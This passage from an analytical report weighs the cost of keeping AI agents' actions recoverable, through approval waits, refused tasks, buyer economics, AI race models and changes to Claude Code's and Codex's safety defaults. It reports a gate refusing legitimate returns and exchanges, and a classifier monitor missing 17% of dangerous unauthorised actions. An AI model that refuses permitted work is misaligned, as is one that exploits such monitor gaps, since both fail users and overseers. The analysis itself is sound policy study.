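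The developer can solve this by ending the transaction at the question. Atomix then sends the question after checking only the earlier work, and the agent can't take it back if it later discovers a problem. This is harmless for a price enquiry, which the agent can follow with a refusal, but not for a binding offer. A negotiation with ten exchanges needs ten transactions, and if a person must approve every message, the agent waits for approval ten times.

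### When there is no undo, or the undo fails

A strict developer can forbid an agent to use any tool whose actions can't be undone. Kang and colleagues provide some evidence of how much this lowers performance. On simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, their gate cut the average task score of gpt-oss-120B from 0.455 to 0.213 and that of Qwen3.5-27B from 0.383 to 0.173. Here too, scores fell most for the strongest agents.

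With gpt-oss-120B, the gate blocked 150 attempts to return an item and 103 to exchange one, because its list classified these actions as having outside effects. But handling returns is a large part of what customers want from such an agent. Kang and colleagues consider the refusals a plausible explanation for the losses, though they didn't check whether each blocked call was legitimate. A shop could avoid many refusals by preparing a compensating action, such as sending the item again.

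Some of the gain on airline bookings may also come from the agent making fewer changes, whether or not a change could be undone. A version of the gate that treated every booking change as irreversible, and so blocked almost everything, raised the smallest Qwen model's score by 0.087. The full gate raised it by 0.080 in a separate test.

Even when a compensating action exists, it can fail. A supplier may refuse a cancellation, or a refund may go to a closed account. Mohammadi and colleagues simulated this by making compensations fail 30% of the time, which left some effects not undone in 43 of 600 transactions. Atomix flagged all 43. Without this tracking, it would have wrongly reported 36 of the 600 as clean. Someone still has to fix the transactions it flags.

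Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions will either both happen or both not happen. If a transaction contains a payment and an email, Atomix releases one after the other, and the second may fail after the first has gone out. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records what happened. A guarantee would require the bank and the mail server to reserve an action first and confirm it later, which most outside services don't support.

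### How often agents take irreversible actions

The total delay depends on how many of an agent's actions need a wait. The largest published count is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's programming interface. A tool call is a single action, such as reading a file or sending an email. Anthropic's model Claude labelled each call using the instructions and conversation that preceded it, and classed 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, as irreversible.

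This and the finding from Waghmare and Sufi's registry, that more than half of the tools that change anything were irreversible, can both be true, because Anthropic counted calls while Waghmare and Sufi counted each tool once, however often agents use it. An agent might read files and run tests a thousand times for every email it sends.

The 0.8% figure is a rough guide and doesn't apply to any particular agent. It covers a single company's customers, who may use agents differently from everyone else. Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons, so it relied on Claude's judgement, with some validation against internal data. Claude also couldn't tell real actions from tests, so Anthropic doesn't know, for example, whether the financial trades that agents ordered took place.

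The sampling method also gives long runs more weight. A coding agent that edits files 500 times contributes 500 calls to the total, while an agent that sends one reminder contributes one or two. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and most coding actions are easy to reverse. The average agent may therefore take irreversible actions more often than 0.8% of the time. Anthropic couldn't calculate this, because it had no reliable way to link calls into complete runs.

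People already approve some irreversible actions before an agent takes them. Claude judged that a human was involved in some way in 73% of the calls, though Anthropic found that Claude often overestimated human involvement. A rule that holds emails for approval adds no delay if an employee already approves every outgoing email. But experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, increasingly let it act without approval.

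### How much delay a ten-minute wait would add

Suppose each call independently has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible. The probability that a run of 100 calls contains no irreversible call, and so never has to wait, would be 0.992^100, or about 45%. If Claude had missed half the irreversible calls and the true rate were 1.6%, that probability would fall to about 20%.

A run of 1,000 calls would contain eight irreversible ones on average, with a 0.03% chance of containing none. If each of the eight had to wait ten minutes for approval and the agent did nothing while waiting, the run would take 80 minutes longer. If the agent could stage all eight for a person to approve together at the end, the delay would be ten minutes.

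How much this matters to a customer depends on how long the run takes anyway. The table shows the total for three speeds. The time per call includes the model's reply.

| Time per call | 1,000 calls without waiting | Eight separate waits | One wait for all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 33 minutes | 113 minutes (+240%) | 43 minutes (+30%) |
| 5 seconds | 83 minutes | 163 minutes (+96%) | 93 minutes (+12%) |
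| 20 seconds | 333 minutes | 413 minutes (+24%) | 343 minutes (+3%) |

The wrapper's eight milliseconds are negligible compared with any of these delays. As models become faster, the same ten-minute wait takes up a larger share of the run, so a developer with a faster agent has more to gain from dropping it.

Batching works only if the agent can continue without the results of the actions it has staged. If the agent's next step depends on the reply to the third of eight emails, the developer needs at least two batches. A person may also need more than ten minutes to read eight emails properly. But the agent loses less time if it has other work to do while it waits.

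Some agents make far more irreversible calls than others, because an agent's job determines which tools it has. An agent that repairs code may never send an email, while one that sends meeting reminders does little else. Irreversible calls also cluster within a run. An agent that emails 80 customers sends the emails one after another, and in other tasks the agent makes an irreversible call only at the end, after comparing the options.

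Suppose all the irreversible calls fell in one run out of ten, at a rate of 80 per 1,000 calls. The average delay with separate waits would still be 80 minutes per run, but nine customers out of ten would not wait at all and the tenth would wait more than 13 hours. If the 80 calls were similar emails, a person could approve the text and the mailing list once, and the delay would fall to ten minutes. If each email depended on the reply to the previous one, batching would not shorten the delay.

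### Which kinds of work would bear most of the tax

No single study has measured the delay, refusals and failed compensations for different kinds of work, but the evidence suggests a rough order.

Recoverability requirements would burden coding agents the least. Most of their actions change files that the developer can restore, and a programmer can usually review all the changes together before they go live. The main exceptions are publishing software and changing a live database, which happen at the end of the work. Requiring the agent to wait once before release would cover most of these cases.

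Recoverability requirements would be a moderate burden on purchasing. An office that orders supplies can often approve a day's orders together, and many suppliers accept cancellations. Waiting for approval is a bigger problem when stock is limited or a price is about to rise. Keeping purchases reversible can also cost money, because refundable tickets are usually more expensive than nonrefundable ones. Negotiations with suppliers are harder to approve in batches, since each message depends on the last reply.

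Delays matter more in customer service because the customer is waiting. Under exact restoration, every reply would count as irreversible, and a ten-minute wait for each of ten replies would add 100 minutes to a short conversation. A workable rule would let ordinary replies go out after an automatic check and hold back only large refunds or promises that bind the company. The shop would also have to prepare compensating actions for returns and exchanges, or it would risk losses like those Kang and colleagues found.

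Recoverability requirements would probably cost the most per action in trading. The price can change during a ten-minute wait for approval, so the trade may no longer be worth making once a person approves it. Reversing a completed trade also costs money. If an agent buys 1,000 shares at $50.02 and can sell them back only at $49.98, it loses $40 before fees, even if the market hasn't moved. If the price has fallen, it loses more. An investor who plans to hold shares for years can easily wait for approval, but an agent that trades on small movements within the day can't. For that kind of trading, a developer might do better to limit how much the agent can hold and to treat selling everything within a set expected loss as an acceptable fallback. The limit would reduce the agent's profits on good trades, and a sudden fall in the market could still push the loss above the expected amount.

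## How large must the cost be before a developer loses customers?

A buyer of a recoverable agent gives up a little on every task and benefits from the recoverability only when the agent makes a damaging error. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often such errors happen, how much damage they do and who pays for it.

### The buyer's break-even condition

Suppose a task is worth v to the buyer, and the recoverability requirement uses up a fraction t of that value through delay, a higher price or refused work. The tax is t × v per task. The agent makes a damaging error with probability p, causing a loss L. The buyer bears a share s of the loss, and other people bear the rest. Recovery reduces the loss by a share r.

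With an unrestricted agent, the buyer loses an average of p × s × L per task to errors. With a recoverable agent, the average falls to p × (1 − r) × s × L, but the buyer also pays the tax. The recoverable agent is therefore worth choosing when

p × r × s × L > t × v.

This assumes that both agents make errors equally often, that recovery reduces everyone's losses in the same proportion and that the buyer cares only about averages.

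For example, suppose the recoverability requirement costs 5% of the value of a $20 task, or $1, and recovering from an error saves 80% of a $100,000 loss, or $80,000. A buyer who bears the whole loss should choose the recoverable agent if the error happens more than once in 80,000 tasks. A buyer who bears a tenth of the loss saves only $8,000, so the error would have to happen more than once in 8,000 tasks to justify that choice.

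The size of the loss matters just as much. If an error causes only $100 of damage, recovery saves $80, and the buyer should accept the $1 tax only if the agent makes such errors more than once in 80 tasks.

The share r counts only what the agent's fallback adds to the protection the buyer already has. If a retailer's nightly backup would save 70% of the loss and the agent's checkpoints would raise this to 80%, r is 0.1. The break-even rate for a retailer that bears the whole loss then rises from one error in 80,000 tasks to one in 10,000. A fallback saves nothing if nobody notices the error in time to use it.

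If the tax is negative, as it may be for coding agents that finish more tasks when they can go back, the buyer should choose the recoverable agent even if damaging errors never happen. If the tax is positive, buyers who can't afford a large loss may accept a higher tax than the condition implies. A small shop might pay $2 per task to avoid a slight risk of bankruptcy, even if the average saving is only $1. But bankruptcy limits how much the shop can lose. If it has $20,000 and causes $100,000 of damage, its creditors and customers bear most of the loss.

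### The largest tax a buyer will accept

Rearranging the condition gives p × r × s × L / v as the largest tax a buyer should accept. The table shows this limit for three invented tasks, each worth $20, with one damaging error in 10,000 tasks and recovery that saves 80% of the loss.

| Task | Loss from an error | Share the buyer bears | Largest acceptable tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the buyer's own customer records | $100,000 | 100% | $8.00 (40%) |
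| Emailing files that contain other people's data | $100,000 | 10% | $0.80 (4%) |
| Drafting an internal report | $1,000 | 100% | $0.08 (0.4%) |

At a tax of 5%, the developer would keep the first buyer and lose the other two. It could keep the second with a discount of just over 20 cents per task, but the third would need a discount of more than 92 cents. As the tax rises, a developer therefore loses buyers one group at a time, starting with those for whom errors do little harm or mostly harm somebody else. The tax also varies between tasks. If it is below 0.4% for a report drafted in a sandbox, the developer keeps the third buyer too.

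Buyers will struggle to apply the condition because they seldom know p. If the true rate is one error in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 200 tasks has a 2% chance of revealing an error. A buyer would need to run about 30,000 tasks, worth $600,000 in this example, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A company that runs a million tasks a year would see about 100 damaging errors and could judge the fallback by experience. Small buyers would have to rely on larger buyers or insurers to publish what they learn.

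### Losses that fall on other people

A buyer can reject a recoverable agent even when the requirement would save more than it costs overall. In the earlier example, the tax is $1 and the loss is $100,000. If errors happen once in 20,000 tasks, recovery saves an average of $4 per task. A buyer that bears only a tenth of the loss saves 40 cents, which is less than the tax, so it chooses the unrestricted agent. That choice costs other people an average of $3.60 per task. With these figures, the buyer rejects a requirement that would be worth its cost overall whenever the error rate is between one in 80,000 and one in 8,000.

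Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with possibly faulty brakes, which could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. The paper predicts that AI companies will spend too little on preventing such harm because they bear only part of it.

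A retailer's agent could cause a similar loss by sending a stranger a list of 50,000 customers. If each customer loses $2 in time and trouble, the total is $100,000, but hardly anyone will sue over $2. The retailer might lose $10,000 to complaints and cancelled orders.

Liability law can make the buyer bear more of the loss. If the retailer had to repay half of what other people lost, its share of the loss would rise from 10% to 55%, and the break-even rate would fall from one error in 8,000 tasks to one in 44,000. A court could also make the developer pay. The developer would then have to add the expected damages to its price, which would reduce the unrestricted agent's price advantage. In both cases, the victims would have to trace the loss to the agent. Askell and colleagues warn that some harms from AI may be too diffuse to pin on one company and others may be larger than any company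 or insurer can pay.

### Fallbacks that buyers cannot check

A buyer who would benefit from recovery still has to believe that the fallback works. If the buyer sees only a one-in-four chance that an advertised fallback would work when needed, the expected saving falls to a quarter. A buyer who bears the whole loss then needs an error rate of at least one in 20,000 tasks, instead of one in 80,000, to justify the $1 tax. A buyer with the same doubts who bears a tenth of the loss needs at least one in 2,000.

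Doubt also gives dishonest developers an advantage. A developer that advertises a fallback but never builds or tests it avoids most of the tax, so it can charge up to $1 less per task than an honest rival. If buyers can't tell the two apart, they choose the cheaper agent. Honest developers then lose sales, working fallbacks become rarer, and buyers have even less reason to pay for one.

Askell and colleagues expect AI buyers to face this difficulty because complex machine-learning models, like aviation software, are hard for outsiders to inspect. Buyers can learn from accidents after a product goes on sale, but they and the public are exposed in the meantime, which makes this an especially poor way to learn about irreversible harm.

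Some fallbacks are easy to test. A retailer can give the agent a copy of its database, let it delete some records and ask it to restore them. It's harder to test a refund that fails only if the customer's account has closed, or a check on outgoing emails that has to catch leaks nobody has thought of. So even a buyer who bears the whole loss has less reason to pay for controls on emails and payments than for file rollback.

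### What happens when rivals race for one prize

Even a developer that would willingly keep the requirement if everyone else did may drop it because it expects a rival to drop it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level z between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus z, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability z and otherwise causes a disaster. If it succeeds, the winner receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − e, where e measures how much a team minds losing. After a disaster, every team receives 0, so if e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

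Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below z − Δ. Winning this way would give it an expected payoff of almost z − Δ, while letting the leader win would give it (1 − e) × z. The leader can therefore raise its own safety until the two are equal, which happens at

z = Δ / e,

or at full safety if Δ is larger than e. If the lead is 0.3 and e is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If losing is only half as bad, the leader can choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

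More teams usually make the race more dangerous. If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, and both μ and e equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If every team knows everyone's capabilities, these figures rise to 67% and 83%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

In this model, safety always slows a team down, and each unit of safety lowers its score by one. How much this matters depends on μ, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting safety. In the version where nobody knows any capabilities, every team chooses full safety once μ is at least e times the number of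 teams. So even a model designed to study a race to the bottom predicts that teams will keep safety measures if the slowdown is small enough. Checkpoints in a sandbox may be such a measure, since buyers are likely to notice a difference in ability between two agents more than a delay of 1 or 2%.

Bova and colleagues also show how a smaller prize would improve safety. If all firms pledged to give part of the winner's profits to good causes, the gap between winning and losing would narrow. If the winner gave away half its profits, and every firm valued the donations as much as its own profits, e would in effect halve and the leader's safety level would double, up to the maximum of 1.

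### When rivals can keep a rule together

Developers don't have to race if each has enough reason to expect the others to hold back. Askell and colleagues analyse this as a choice between cooperating and defecting, where cooperating means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety. Cooperating developers still compete on everything else. The table shows one developer's profit for each combination of choices, using invented numbers.

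| | Rival keeps the requirement | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the requirement | 10 | 4 |
| Developer drops it | 12 | 6 |

The developer earns 2 more by dropping the requirement, whatever its rival does. If the rival's profits follow the same pattern, both drop it and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it.

Now suppose that accidents drive away some customers of a developer that drops the requirement alone, so its profit falls from 12 to 9. If h is the probability that the rival keeps the requirement, the developer should keep it when

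10h + 4(1 − h) > 9h + 6(1 − h),

which is true when h is greater than two-thirds. Trust now matters, whereas before no amount of trust would have been enough.

Askell and colleagues say developers are more likely to cooperate when defecting alone is less profitable. They list four other changes that also make cooperation more likely: more trust that rivals will cooperate, a larger gain if everyone does, a smaller loss for a developer that cooperates alone, and a larger loss if everyone defects. They suggest that drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and buyers make unsafe products expensive for the seller.

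Askell and colleagues assume that responsible development takes time and money and that the first company to market has at least a moderate advantage. They describe this as a pessimistic case, since later entrants sometimes do better by learning from the first. They also point out that cooperation is easier when companies meet repeatedly, because each can build trust and punish a rival that defects.

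But companies can punish only the violations they can detect, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping to an agreement. Compliance with a recoverability requirement is especially hard to check because a developer can relax the requirement without changing the published rule.

### When safety doesn't slow a developer down

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies the price of computing power using a model in which the size of the tax can vary. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner receives a prize if nobody causes a disaster, and a disaster harms every developer.

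Jensen and colleagues describe the trade-off with two equations:

safety = A × X^α × performance^(−θ)

performance = B × Y^β

Here, X and Y are the computing power used for safety and performance, and safety is measured as the odds of avoiding a disaster. A and B set how productive that computing power is, and α and β set how quickly the results improve as it increases. If θ is large, better performance makes the AI much harder to keep safe, so the safety tax is high. If θ is close to zero or negative, there is little or no tax. Jensen and colleagues suggest this may be the case when buyers want only safe products, as with self-driving cars.

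The effect of cheaper computing power depends on θ. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance. Performance rises by 41%. The odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19% if θ is 0.5, but fall by 16% if θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find that when the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes the race more dangerous only if θ is greater than α/β.

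For agents, θ may depend on the type of action. Coding agents will still work on files that a developer can copy as they become more capable, and cheaper computing makes the copies cheaper. More capable negotiating agents may commit users to larger and more complicated deals, which are harder to cancel. If so, progress in AI would reduce the tax on coding agents and raise it on negotiating agents.

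A developer with a clear lead can also invest more in safety. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster as unlikely as desired, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend more on safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. A developer with a narrow lead may therefore be more likely to relax a recoverability requirement than one with a wide lead.

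### An experiment with paired rivals

All these models assume that developers calculate their best choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people do when they play such a race for money. Of the 471 people recruited through the online platform Prolific, 340 completed the experiment.

Each participant played the role of a technology company and competed against one other person. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved the company forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other person chose. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2.

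The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45% chance of losing everything.

In an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time from the second round onwards when the maximum risk was 90%, and 55.8% when it was 60%. Before the experiment, the two researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at the higher risk. Participants' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices.

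In the 10% group, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The difference from each of the other groups was about a third of a standard deviation, which is small to moderate. But Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The effect of the risk level was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

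Participants' clearest tendency was to copy their rivals. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the other person had chosen it in the previous round. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time.

The effect in the title is weaker. When both people had chosen Safe in the previous round, each additional step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it wasn't significant in a version of the analysis that left out each person's first choice (p = 0.113). After rounds in which both had chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with people who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

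Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution against treating the patterns as causal. The experiment also had no customers who could prefer a safe company, and a setback harmed only the winner. The experiment is modest evidence that one developer's visible decision to relax a requirement could prompt others to follow, and weaker evidence that developers who fall behind will be the first to relax it.

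### How much the prize adds to the pressure

A developer may move too fast because it wants to win, or because it bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, each of three AI companies decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI systems more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all three. Arriving first improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it. A company with a one-year head start has 2.5 times a given rival's odds of winning.

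Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe, before a company would accept it. If a common rule slowed all three companies together, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points would make up for receiving the profits a month later. A company acting alone counts only a third of the danger it creates, so it would need three times that reduction, or 0.75 points. It would also lose ground in the contest for the prize, which raises the required reduction by another 7.5 points, to about 8.3.

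In Gan's main scenario, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would lengthen this to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%. If only one company slowed to the common pace, the others would cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. The risk would then fall to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

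The figures are illustrative, and the importance of the prize comes partly from how Gan set up the model. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend 50% of their computing power on research. The prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over two ways of calculating its share. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, its share falls to 44%.

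Gan also tests what happens if every company must devote more computing power to safety. When the required share rises from 5% to 25%, racing companies increase the share they devote to capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk still falls, from 75% to 53.6%, but the faster capability research offsets part of the benefit. Developers under a recoverability requirement might respond similarly, by giving agents riskier work because a fallback exists.

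Gan leaves customer revenue out of the companies' payoffs, which is the most important omission for the market in agents. A company that slows down in the model can lose the prize, but it can't win over buyers who value its caution.

### From a single prize to repeated sales

An agent developer makes millions of small sales instead of competing for one prize. It can try to win back customers it has lost, and it can still make a profit with the second-best agent. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this corresponds to a smaller e, which allows the leader to choose more safety. A developer can also drop the recoverability requirement, see what happens and restore it in the next version.

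Customers who buy repeatedly can also punish a developer for accidents by leaving. Suppose, using invented figures, that the requirement costs the developer $1 per task and damaging errors happen once in 20,000 tasks. Customers leave only if the damage isn't repaired, and recovery repairs it in 80% of cases. Dropping the requirement then saves the developer $25,000 for each additional unrepaired accident. If each customer would bring in $10,000 of profit over several years, losing the affected customer isn't enough to deter the developer unless two others hear about the accident and leave too. Repeat business therefore protects the requirement only if customers are valuable or news of accidents spreads.

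The harm from an agent's error is also more local than the disasters in the race models. If one developer's agent deletes a retailer's records, a rival may gain a customer. Buyers can more easily punish the right company, but developers have one less reason to cooperate because they don't fear a disaster that would hurt them all. The exception is an accident serious enough to frighten buyers away from every agent or to bring in stricter laws.

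A developer's need for repeat sales doesn't protect people who never bought the agent. If a business's agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, that customer has no contract with the developer to cancel.

The race models fit better when early sales are hard to reverse. Askell and colleagues list several advantages the first company in a market can gain, including customers who find it expensive to switch and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. A company that has connected an agent to its payroll, orders and email may need months to replace it. If most companies choose their first agent within the same year or two, the competition between developers will be much closer to a race for a prize, and a developer that expects to lose customers for a decade may not be willing to keep a requirement that slows its agent by 5%. Profits from agents can also pay for the next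 generation of models, so a developer that believes it is in a race to build more powerful AI may treat each lost sale as more serious than the lost revenue alone would justify.

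## Are AI developers already relaxing such requirements?

No large AI developer appears to have published a recoverability requirement for its agents, so there is no formal rule to relax. But developers publish the default settings of their coding agents, which determine when an agent saves a checkpoint and when it asks before running a destructive command. Anthropic and OpenAI both changed these defaults in late 2025 and 2026. Anthropic mainly reduced how often a person approves an action in advance. OpenAI switched off a tool for undoing actions, which comes closer to giving up recoverability.

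### How Anthropic replaced the user's approval

Claude Code originally asked for the user's approval before every file change and every shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default "purposefully conservative" and notes that users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Users could turn off the approval requests, but Anthropic advises doing so only in an isolated environment. In early 2026, Anthropic added a middle option called auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews risky actions in place of the user.

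Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, a week after *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change. In October, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most of its other apps on these plans. By late November, Anthropic's *Permission modes* listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive coding sessions on every plan. Users can switch back, and organisations can turn auto mode off. Agents that run from a script with nobody present start in a stricter mode, where Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless it was approved in advance.

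In auto mode, the agent can edit most files in the project without review. Most shell commands go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, overwriting the shared history of a project and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The agent then looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

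These rules target irreversible actions, but they aren't a recoverability requirement. A user can lift many of the blocks by naming the exact action, and the agent may then carry it out without a fallback. Claude Code comes closest to checking for a fallback with Git commands that discard unsaved work. Before running one, it checks whether there is any unsaved work and shows the classifier the result.

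Anthropic also tightened one rule and later made it optional. Claude Code asks the user before deleting something like their home directory, even in the mode that skips nearly all questions. A version from the second half of 2026 made it refuse the deletion if the user doesn't answer within two minutes. A later version lets users turn off this protection in that mode, through a setting whose name includes the words "even more dangerously skip permissions".

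### How many users had stopped approving actions

Many users had stopped approving actions one by one before Anthropic changed the default. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the work it does after one prompt), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

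Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong, instead of checking every action beforehand. This fits the figures, but other things could have contributed. Manual approval was the default, so some users may have taken a while to change it. People who reached 750 sessions presumably trusted the product more than those who gave up after ten. They may also have interrupted the agent more because they gave it harder tasks.

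An interruption doesn't necessarily prevent harm. Users interrupted Claude to supply technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

By the summer, a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all permission prompts. Users who still saw these prompts approved 97% of them, but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. People may think harder about a plan than about one of many shell commands, although they can also reject a plan simply because they want a different design.

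Anthropic tested how well people review such prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own projects.

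### Why skipping approval doesn't mean giving up recovery

Approval comes before an action and recovery comes after it, and a user can have either without the other. A programmer who commits all their work to Git before letting an agent edit freely can restore the earlier version. A programmer who approves every command can still lose work permanently by approving one that deletes a file they never committed.

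Rollback can give users a good reason to stop approving actions. Suppose one command in 1,000 would destroy $200 worth of work, and reading an approval prompt takes a programmer five seconds, worth about 8 cents. The table shows how much each prompt saves on average, depending on how attentive the programmer is and whether rollback can recover 90% of the loss. All the figures except the 13.6% are invented.

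| | Programmer catches every harmful command | Programmer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| No rollback | 20 cents | 2.7 cents |
| Rollback recovers 90% | 2 cents | 0.3 cents |

An attentive programmer should read every approval prompt if there is no rollback, but with rollback, reading a prompt takes about four times as much effort as it saves. An inattentive programmer gains too little from the prompts to justify reading them, with or without rollback. Rollback and approval are therefore substitutes when the agent's actions can be undone. Rollback can't undo an email to a stranger, so approval keeps its full value there.

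Rollback also makes it safer to supervise agents by interrupting them. Stopping an agent a minute after it has deleted a folder helps only if someone can restore the folder. Anthropic advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action and to focus instead on whether people can intervene effectively. This advice suits Anthropic's commercial interests, because the company sells agents that work faster without such approvals. But if people are to intervene after the fact, someone has to make sure the agent's actions can still be undone, so Anthropic's position supports requiring recoverability better than it supports requiring neither recoverability nor approval.

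### What Claude Code can and can't restore

Claude Code's checkpoints provide only part of the recovery that would justify no longer requiring approval for the agent's actions. Claude Code saves the state of the files before every prompt and keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, by default for about 30 days. According to Anthropic, a user can rewind changes that the agent made with its file-editing tools, but not changes it made through shell commands, such as deleting a file. Rewinding also doesn't undo most edits by subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts.

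Anthropic's *File checkpointing* listed the same limitation for shell commands in December 2025, so the limitation remained while Anthropic moved users away from approving those commands. It is technically avoidable, since Dong and colleagues' DeltaBox system restores files inside a sandbox no matter which command changed them.

The design gives some protection for actions that the checkpoints don't cover. Shell commands mostly go through the classifier, while edits that a user can rewind mostly skip it. The risk is greatest when the classifier misses a harmful command, because the user may not have been asked to approve it and may be unable to undo it.

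Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier screening the agent's actions let through 17%, or about nine, of 52 real attempts to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who had been reviewing every action carefully.

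Users are also giving Claude Code more work that its checkpoints cover poorly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions spent mainly on operating software, such as deploying programs and configuring systems, rose from 14% to 21%. Restoring a file doesn't undo a faulty deployment that customers have already used. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average and sometimes over 100, so a user who rewinds to the last prompt may also discard a lot of good work.

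Auto mode's move to other apps in October 2026 raises the same problem. Anthropic says it tested auto mode before making it the default in Claude Code, but the figures it published apply only to Claude Code. Programmers can usually inspect and restore old versions of their files, but people who use an agent for office work often can't, and the agent may be acting on systems that belong to others.

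### Why OpenAI switched off undo

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used to save a hidden snapshot of the user's files each turn, which the user could restore by typing "/undo". Around the end of 2025, *chore: un-ship undo*, a change to Codex's code, turned these snapshots off by default and removed the command. Another change, *chore: drop undo from the docs*, removed undo from the documentation, which had listed it as an experimental feature enabled by default. This is the clearest example from the period of a developer weakening recovery.

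The code change that withdrew undo doesn't include a reason, but the feature had a serious bug that could erase changes users had prepared for their next save in Git. *Fix: /undo destructively interacts with git staging* (GalaxyDetective, 2025) repaired it on 20 December 2025. The numbering of the code changes suggests that OpenAI withdrew undo soon afterwards. It may have decided that an unreliable undo was worse than none. Cursor, another coding tool, had a similar bug that made its undo delete files instead of restoring them. In *Critical Data Loss Bug*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a reply advised users to save their work in Git frequently until a fix was ready.

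OpenAI may also have thought that few people needed the feature. In */undo and Conversation Pollution in Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the original poster reports that Eric Traut, who works on Codex, said people save their work in Git or ask Codex to reverse its own changes. But Git restores only what someone has saved, and an agent may not remember exactly what it changed.

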